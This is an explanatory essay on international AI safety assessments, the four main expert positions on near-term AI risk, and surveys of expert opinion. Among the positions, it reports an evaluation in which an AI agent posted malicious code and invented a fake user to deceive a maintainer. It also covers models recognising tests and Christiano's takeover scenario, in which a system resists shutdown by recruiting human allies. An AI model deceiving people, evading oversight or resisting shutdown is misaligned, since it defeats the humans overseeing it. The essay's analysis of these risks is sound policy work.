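# Independent scientific assessments of AI risk, and why experts and the public disagree

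## Background: AI summits, scientific assessments and who counts as an expert

A scientific assessment of AI is a commissioned synthesis of existing research, written by a named group of experts to inform policy. The experts review findings on what AI systems can do, what harm the systems might cause and how people can reduce that harm, and they judge how far the evidence supports each finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has given governments such assessments of climate change for decades, but governments have had them on advanced AI only since 2024. The longest-running AI assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. A forty-member United Nations panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

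Governments asked for these assessments because experts disagree about AI risk. Some AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction, while others think it never will and that more ordinary harms deserve attention instead. Members of the public, who have to live with the results, often disagree with both. This raises the questions of why informed people disagree when they can read the same research, and how a group of experts can write an assessment that those people and their governments will trust.

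### Why governments wanted a report

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set out the risks of AI in a speech six days before the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud as dangers. He described loss of control, in which nobody controls AI systems or has a clear way to regain control, as the most unlikely and most extreme case. He cited a statement by hundreds of AI experts that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen.

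Sunak argued that governments cannot work together on a risk that they understand differently, or write sensible laws for a technology that they do not yet understand. He said that only the companies that built AI models were then testing their safety, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He therefore proposed that a panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, publish a report on the state of AI science. He modelled the panel on the IPCC, which he described as a body set up to reach an international scientific consensus.

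The summit agreed to a slightly different, more modest aim. The chair's statement of 2 November, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), promised "a shared science-based understanding" and did not mention consensus. This was probably more realistic, since people can share an understanding of where they disagree. But three months later, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* again referred to "a broad consensus", this time on AI safety research.

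Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, backed the report, as did the European Union. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead it and supplied the secretariat. His team's task was only to summarise the best existing research on the most capable AI models and identify what researchers should study next. It could not make recommendations on policy or regulation. People who write assessments call this rule "policy-relevant but not prescriptive", meaning that they report evidence relevant to a decision and leave the decision to governments.

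The commission responded to a difficulty that Bengio and his co-authors later named the evidence dilemma. A government that acts before the evidence on a risk is firm may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but one that waits may find that it is too late to act. The comparison with the IPCC is weakest on this point, because climate scientists had long records of measurement to work from. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that improve quickly, evidence on their risks that emerges slowly, and developers with commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

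### The summits and their assessments

Each later summit has had a new host, and up to 2026 Bengio's team published a report shortly before each one.

| Summit | Date | Assessment prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | None; governments commissioned the report here |
| Seoul, Republic of Korea | May 2024 | Interim report, 17 May 2024 |
| Paris, France | February 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report, 29 January 2025 |
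| New Delhi, India | February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report, 3 February 2026 |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | None announced by the host as of August 2026 |

The document began as the "State of the Science" report, became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, and had its present title by the time of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A year between editions was a long time in such a fast-moving field, so the team also issued two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. Bengio explained in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the updates were meant to give decision-makers timely information before the second full report.

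The summits changed their names too. Bletchley Park was a "Safety" summit, Paris an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit. The theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the announcement from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), lists prosperity as the first of the summit's two priorities and trustworthy, safe use as the second. So the summits have broadened, while the assessment has kept safety in its title and narrowed its subject. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

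The United Nations panel reports to a separate series of UN meetings, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and a second in New York in May 2027, for which the panel will write its next annual report. Delegates to the Swiss summit, a month after the New York session, should therefore have at least one new assessment to read.

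### General-purpose AI and risk

The Bletchley statement used the term "frontier AI" for the most capable models of the day. The reports that followed use a broader term, "general-purpose AI", for AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is the program that turns an input into an output, and a system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, so that people can use them. General-purpose AI includes large language models, which produce text after training on huge amounts of it, and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results.

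The boundary is less obvious than those examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues count some programs that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other jobs, such as designing new molecules. A program that only recognises faces falls outside the definition, although many people would name it as their first worry about AI. The 2026 edition narrows its subject further to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This mostly excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, so the limited coverage of privacy, for example, does not imply a judgement that privacy is safe.

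Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. For example, if one danger has a one-in-ten chance each year of injuring 1,000 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of injuring 100 million, multiplication gives an expected 100 injuries a year for each.

Few people would treat the two alike, and there are decent reasons not to. A society can recover repeatedly from the first kind of event, but perhaps not from the second. Anyone can also check the one-in-ten estimate against the record after twenty years, whereas the one-in-a-million estimate rests on argument and analogy for as long as nothing happens. Because the definition does not specify how to weigh a rare catastrophe against a common injury, two people can accept it, agree on every number and still rank the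 dangers differently.

They may also be using different baselines when they talk about "the risk" of an AI model. Some may mean all the danger involved, while others mean the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, a model might be able to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe. That information is dangerous, but how much danger the model adds depends partly on whether a library book already contains the same explanation.

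### Assessments, tests, surveys and forecasts

News coverage often runs together four kinds of evidence about AI that answer different questions.

In a test, evaluators give a particular model a set of tasks and record what it does. The Bletchley summit dealt with testing in a separate session and a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The parties were ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which supported Bengio's report, was not among them. People confuse testing with the report partly because the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was set up to test models and also houses the report's secretariat.

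A test result holds for one model under the conditions of the test. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to interpret.

An opinion survey measures what its respondents believe. If most of them expect a disaster, how much that should influence anyone else depends on what the respondents know and how they came to be in the sample.

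A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a stated date, so that others can score the prediction later. Surveys sometimes collect forecasts, so the two categories can overlap. A scenario describes one way events could go and need not include a probability. The 2026 report contains forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions. It also contains four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to a sharp acceleration.

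An assessment can draw on all of these, for example when judging the risk from biological weapons. In 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon, and released them with extra safeguards. Those tests are evidence about what the models could contribute, but they do not measure the likelihood of an attack. A survey would show how worried biologists are, and a forecaster could estimate the probability of an attack before 2030. The assessor has to consider the test results alongside whatever else is known, including the practical obstacles a would-be attacker faces with materials and equipment. Bengio and colleagues did this and reported that it remains hard to judge how much those obstacles still hold people back.

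### Who counts as an expert

The UK government described the 2025 report as the work of 100 AI experts, a term that covers people with quite different jobs and expertise. Bengio and colleagues list just over thirty writers for the 2026 edition, from universities, think tanks and research organisations. Some are safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Daron Acemoglu, an eminent economist.

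Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair. The first panel had 32 members, including Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony; Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology; and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser. Each sat on the panel as an expert because they had been nominated. Company staff also took part as industry reviewers. The 2026 edition lists 18 firms in that group, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the consultancy Deloitte.

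Survey researchers need a rule they can apply to thousands of names, so they often choose authors from the programmes of AI conferences. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, chose its experts in roughly this way when it compared their views with the public's. Forecasting researchers compare domain experts, who work on the subject in question, with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects but may know little about AI.

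Each rule for choosing experts selects people with different knowledge and motives. Many safety researchers chose their field because they already thought AI dangerous, so a sample of them will lean towards concern. That does not mean they are wrong. Company staff have seen models that outsiders have not, but their employers profit from the technology, which could tempt them to play down its dangers or, to impress investors, play up its power. Conference authors know how the models work, but that mostly helps them judge what a model can do. Epidemiologists are better placed to estimate how many people an engineered disease would kill, and economists to estimate how many jobs would vanish. Superforecasters have a measured record, but only on questions that resolved within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting catastrophes from AI.

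The mix of people sampled can greatly change a headline figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that members of one group typically give a disaster a 20 per cent chance and members of another give it 2 per cent. A sample drawn equally from both averages 11 per cent. If only a tenth of the sample comes from the first group, the average falls to 3.8 per cent, even though everyone's estimate is the same as before.

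Priorities showed a similar pattern in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that only governments put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first. Most of the other groups put safety first. The submissions were not a random sample of any population, so the totals mean little, but an organiser who had heard only from governments would have set a different agenda.

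## What experts believe about near-term AI: four positions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks these fears are overblown. All three know how the technology works, so understanding it is not enough to settle the question.

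Expert opinion about the next few years of AI falls roughly into four positions. One group thinks a catastrophe is plausible within years. A second expects AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. A third wants governments to deal with present harms and the power of AI companies before more speculative dangers. A fourth thinks the benefits are large, the extreme risks unlikely and delay harmful. One person can hold parts of several positions, and people who disagree have worked together on the International AI Safety Report.

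### Catastrophe is plausible within years

Hinton hosted three public lectures by Paul Christiano in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

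Christiano said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions people now make on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen fighting the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. He said that even if people survived, they would no longer govern themselves.

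Christiano gave several probabilities, which rest on different assumptions. He put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. On a podcast the following week, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task) within a year unless the industry slows down. He said he spoke as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. Other experts' estimates vary enormously.

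Christiano's argument starts from the speed of progress. He cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but his *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) also describes rapid progress, over a longer period. It tracks the length of software tasks that leading AI systems complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is about threefold growth a year, and every three to four months since 2024, which is eightfold to sixteenfold growth a year.

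AI itself may now be causing some of this acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. If AI systems did most of the work of building better ones, each generation could speed up the development of the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

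Speed would matter less if people could be sure what goals the systems were pursuing. Hinton and Christiano think people can't be sure, because training rewards a model for answers that score well, and an answer can score well without helping. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's main example, from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to vouch for the code. The agent was still working on a task that people had set, so the incident is weak evidence that AI systems will seek power for its own sake. It is better evidence for Christiano's narrower point, that a system can treat people as obstacles to whatever goal it has.

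More capable systems may also be harder to supervise. Hinton compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Christiano and Bengio's team are both concerned that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them.

Christiano also doesn't think governments could simply switch off a hostile system. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's view that such a system could resist by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

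Christiano therefore wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months, possibly as long as a year. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary with stolen methods could race ahead. He admitted that few people share this view.

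All of this is compatible with AI doing a lot of good. Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now thinks whether they are good depends on keeping them under control, which nobody knows how to do.

Critics of such scenarios often argue that they leave out how society would respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes this objection to "gradual disempowerment", a slower kind of catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. In their scenario, AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests and people cannot reverse the change. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that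 makes them better. In Jedlička's view, people would notice the change and organise against it. The resulting conflict could divert the process, or do serious damage before advanced AI arrived, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

The objection is stronger against a slow decline than against a takeover within three years, which would leave people less time to organise. Christiano's lecture also contains a reply to the objection. He expects governments to resist and gives reasons why they might fail, but those reasons don't establish how likely failure is.

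### AI will transform society, but institutions set the pace

Many people who expect AI to change almost everything still think Christiano's timetable is far too short. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea.

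They divide progress into stages. Researchers develop more capable models, companies turn those models into products, people learn to use the products well, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a breakthrough in the first may do little to speed up the last. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm caused by the failure to modernise.

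Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds figures on how slowly people adopt new AI capabilities. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Both figures are now old, but they show that hundreds of millions of people can have access to a capability and barely use it.

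Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, since it concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities. Most of the weekly news about AI therefore cannot test it. Better tests would be how fast companies reorganise around AI, how many jobs change and whether the economy grows much faster than before.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, who have founded a research organisation to study these bottlenecks, give the most recent statement of the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether the person takes seriously the obstacles to that transformation. They think many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Another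 group takes only the obstacles seriously and tries to protect existing professions and institutions from change. The missing quadrant is made up of people who take both seriously.

In medicine, for example, enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Sceptics reply that AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but think the sceptics should also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by replacing part of it with computer simulation, so that the drugs reach patients.

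They apply similar reasoning to danger. Harm happens when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to prevent it besides making the model itself safe. For example, a bank can require a person to approve large transfers, so that a misaligned AI agent can't make one on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping control of AI without solving alignment does not seem particularly hard. Narayanan's presentation of *AI as Normal Technology* to a World Bank conference said of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The group mainly recommends resilience, meaning that institutions should be able to adapt to harms nobody foresaw.

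Recursive self-improvement is the biggest challenge to this position. If AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, they might find ways around obstacles that have slowed every earlier technology. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any previous technology has, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide to AI.

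Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that the most important limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by redesigning itself. A drug designed by a better model still needs a hospital to run its trial and a regulator to approve it. They conceded that they would be more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened, and that they would then probably be wrong altogether, not just slightly. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues took the possibility seriously enough to make it the first item on their research agenda.

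They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. Mathematics is the clearest example of easily checked work, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But when AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions in an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them all. AI research needs both kinds of work, so a great deal depends on how long the gap lasts, which an experiment on the agents of 2026 cannot show.

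### Present harms and concentrated power come first

Narayanan and Kapoor also have critics on the other side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects the word "normal" altogether. Calling a technology normal can make it sound like something that schools and workers have to accept. Many scholars and writers think people should first ask who is building AI, who profits from it and who is already getting hurt.

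On this view, the long argument about superintelligence has been a distraction. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace it to the science fiction of the 1990s, in which machines suddenly surpass people and then either wipe them out or serve them, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks. Researchers disagree about the scientific standing of claims about AGI, the motives behind those claims, and the meaning of "intelligence" and "generality".

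The concern about motives is partly about power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Anyone who believes this has a reason to give those leaders more money and authority. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by The Maybe for *Beware the AI Prophets*, calls such a prediction a command disguised as a description. When an executive says that AI will do your job next year, your employer may believe it, buy the product and reorganise the company, making the prediction come true.

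A handful of companies already control most of the leading research. Jedlička lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, along with a few others and the investors and government agencies that support them. People in this camp would judge AI's benefits by who receives them, and they find this concentration alarming even if AI does not become much more capable. They think the most likely outcome over the next few years is that AI weakens workers' bargaining position, spreads misinformation and changes personal relationships, while most of the profits go to a few firms.

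The case for acting on these harms first is that they have identifiable victims, whom researchers can count and courts can compensate. Governments also have laws and agencies that deal with employment, fraud and competition, whereas nobody has experience regulating a superintelligence.

But predicted near-term harms do not always occur. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people thought AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, and as of September 2025 this had not happened on the scale they feared. Most observers did not expect chatbots to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, as some did. Some disputes about present harm also depend on values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares interviews with Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's evidence that companions reduce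 loneliness. He doubted whether people should want the relief an artificial partner provides, and another study of loneliness would not resolve that doubt.

Several objections to putting present harms first come from people who share the concern about power. One is that a warning can be true even if it serves the interests of the person giving it. Amodei, Altman and Musk, who lead rival AI companies, all backed calls to slow AI down in September 2026. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the three had selfish reasons but conclude that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Selfish motives are also a less plausible explanation for some people's warnings than for others'. Christiano, for example, wants companies to stop some of their most valuable research, including the company whose parent's board he sits on.

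Kapoor and colleagues raise a different difficulty, that protecting people from disruption can keep useful technology from them. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

Véliz recommends preparing for the future rather than trying to predict it. This is a better reply than the charge of bad faith, because it does not depend on knowing who is right about superintelligence. Rules that stop a few companies from controlling everyone's AI would be useful if AI stayed roughly as it is, and they might also help in Christiano's scenario, in which nobody can tell whether an AI or its owner is responsible for events. The two camps still compete for legislators' time, and a law on chatbot companions would not help prevent an AI takeover.

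### The benefits are large, extreme risks are unlikely and delay is costly

LeCun gave a detailed argument for optimism in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He concluded that people overstate the danger of rogue superintelligence, AI-designed bioweapons and mass persuasion, and that developers can manage all three by building AI gradually and adding countermeasures as they go. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break his argument down into its premises.

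LeCun argues that an AI system trying to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He supports this with a broader historical claim that each technological breakthrough has led people to invent defences against it. He adds that advances spread through the industry so quickly that no one can keep a decisive lead for long.

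The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of intelligence. Since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he has argued that being clever is different from wanting something, so there is no reason to expect a clever machine to want to dominate people. Hinton made almost the same distinction in Toronto, saying that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want", but he found it frightening. If intelligence does not determine a system's goals, the danger depends on how reliably developers can choose those goals, and Pinker trusts them to do so much more than Hinton does. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker accordingly separates AI safety from AI doom.

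The argument against delay is that people suffer and die while they wait for useful technology. If medicines designed with AI would save a million lives a year, to use an invented number, then holding AI back for a year would mean a million more deaths. Many AI executives expect far greater benefits, and some predict a century of progress within a few years.

The same arithmetic can also support delay. About 8 billion people are alive, so a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000 would save more than a million lives on average. Opponents of delay therefore need to show that the risk is tiny or that waiting would hardly reduce it. LeCun thinks that developers learn to make AI safe by building it, in which case a pause would teach them little. Christiano's own fear of stolen algorithms suggests that a pause by some companies could just let others get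 ahead. The calculation also relies on a probability that nobody can check against past events.

A more basic objection is that some mistakes allow no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He likens the task to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Spam filters work well enough because people can tolerate the junk that gets through, but they could not tolerate an occasional engineered pandemic. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but they disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

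Optimists answer that improvement will be gradual enough for people to catch failures while they are small. The progress since LeCun's interview makes that harder to assume. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics such as Pinker and Narayanan, thinks their best arguments show at most that AI will change the world more slowly and less completely than Christiano expects, not that it will change it in a different direction. Because he knows of no argument that rules out the faster course, he thinks governments should give it serious weight.

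The debate can also turn personal. The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. He challenged Pinker to a public debate, but Pinker preferred to exchange letters because he thought live debates were too confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonourable.

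### Where the positions part

| Position | Capabilities | Benefits | Risks | Most likely next few years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is plausible within years | Superintelligence could arrive within a year or a few | Possibly large, if people keep control | Takeover by AI systems, with many deaths | Very fast progress and a high risk of takeover unless governments slow it |
| Institutions set the pace | Quick improvement, but a lasting weakness in open-ended work | Large, over decades, if institutions reform | Accidents, misuse and inequality; people can keep control | Gradual, uneven change with social effects that nobody predicted |
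| Present harms come first | Uncertain, and less important than who controls AI | Depend on who receives them | Lost jobs, misinformation, damaged relationships, concentrated power | A few companies gain money and influence at other people's expense |
| Delay is costly | Steady improvement, with defences that keep up | Very large, and each year's delay loses some | Manageable; extreme risks are unlikely | Useful products, with developers fixing problems as they appear |

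Most of the experts in this table accept that AI is improving quickly, so another impressive model will not settle their disagreement. They disagree partly about whether greater intelligence would give an AI system power outside the computer. Christiano thinks it would, because the system could deceive and recruit people. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, regulators and ordinary organisational habits would limit its power.

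They also disagree about how much warning people would get. Gradual development is a good plan if early failures are small and instructive, but not if AI systems behave well in tests and fail badly only once they are powerful. The incident Christiano described is consistent with either expectation, since the agent deceived people and the evaluators found out.

LeCun and Christiano both think that new algorithms spread quickly between companies. LeCun finds this reassuring because it prevents anyone from keeping a decisive lead, while Christiano finds it dangerous because a careful company can't slow down without a careless one catching up. People who worry most about concentrated power might even welcome rapid spread, if it reached beyond the same few firms.

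Finally, they disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Christiano would stop some research now, and LeCun would carry on and correct mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues would spend more on resilience, and critics of the industry would start with the harms that people can already document. A government could do some of each, but it could not pause the development of better algorithms without accepting the drawbacks of delay.

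## Why experts disagree: surveys and structured debates

To learn how common each position is among experts and why people hold it, researchers have looked beyond a few famous names. Some have surveyed thousands of AI specialists. Others have paid a few opponents to argue with each other for weeks, or analyzed the arguments that experts make in public.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

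The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and one in ten gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Sorting experts into optimists and pessimists therefore hides the fact that one person can expect AI to go well and still think the chance of disaster unacceptably high.

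The wording of the question also changed the answers. Grace and colleagues gave different versions to different random groups. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The mean rose by only a fifth, to 19.4 per cent, so the doubling is probably due in part to people's preference for round numbers. A third version added a limit of 100 years, and its median was still 5 per cent.

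The effect was much larger for questions about timing. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave it the same chance of being able to do so for every *occupation* by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower estimates.

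"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests why this number can be so unstable. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably answer one in six, counting only the star you know about. If they ask whether a star could come up, you could reasonably answer four in six. Most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, so two experts who know the same things might give very different numbers.

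The median has been fairly stable over time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a median of 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes in the first AI Impacts survey, and the medians in the 2022 round were 5 and 10 per cent on the two questions that Grace and colleagues repeated in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found a lower median of 2 per cent in a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

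None of this shows what AI researchers think now. Only 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and they answered less than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers still rely on their answers. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the 2023 figures as its expert benchmark for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent on a slightly different version of the question. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so it was not a random sample, and self-selection could also bias any survey that most invited people don't answer.

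### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Each side has accused the other of ignorance. When Grace and colleagues asked how much of people's concern about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 per cent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many safety researchers suspect that their critics have never read the case for concern.

Severin Field investigated the second suspicion in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Around a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

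Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

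The clusters are tendencies, and many people did not fit them neatly. For example, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, which is sensible, since a risk can be both exaggerated and serious.

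Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. Only 21 per cent knew this term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with that term, 15 per cent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else.

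Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but they fit several others equally well:

- Concern may come first. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary.
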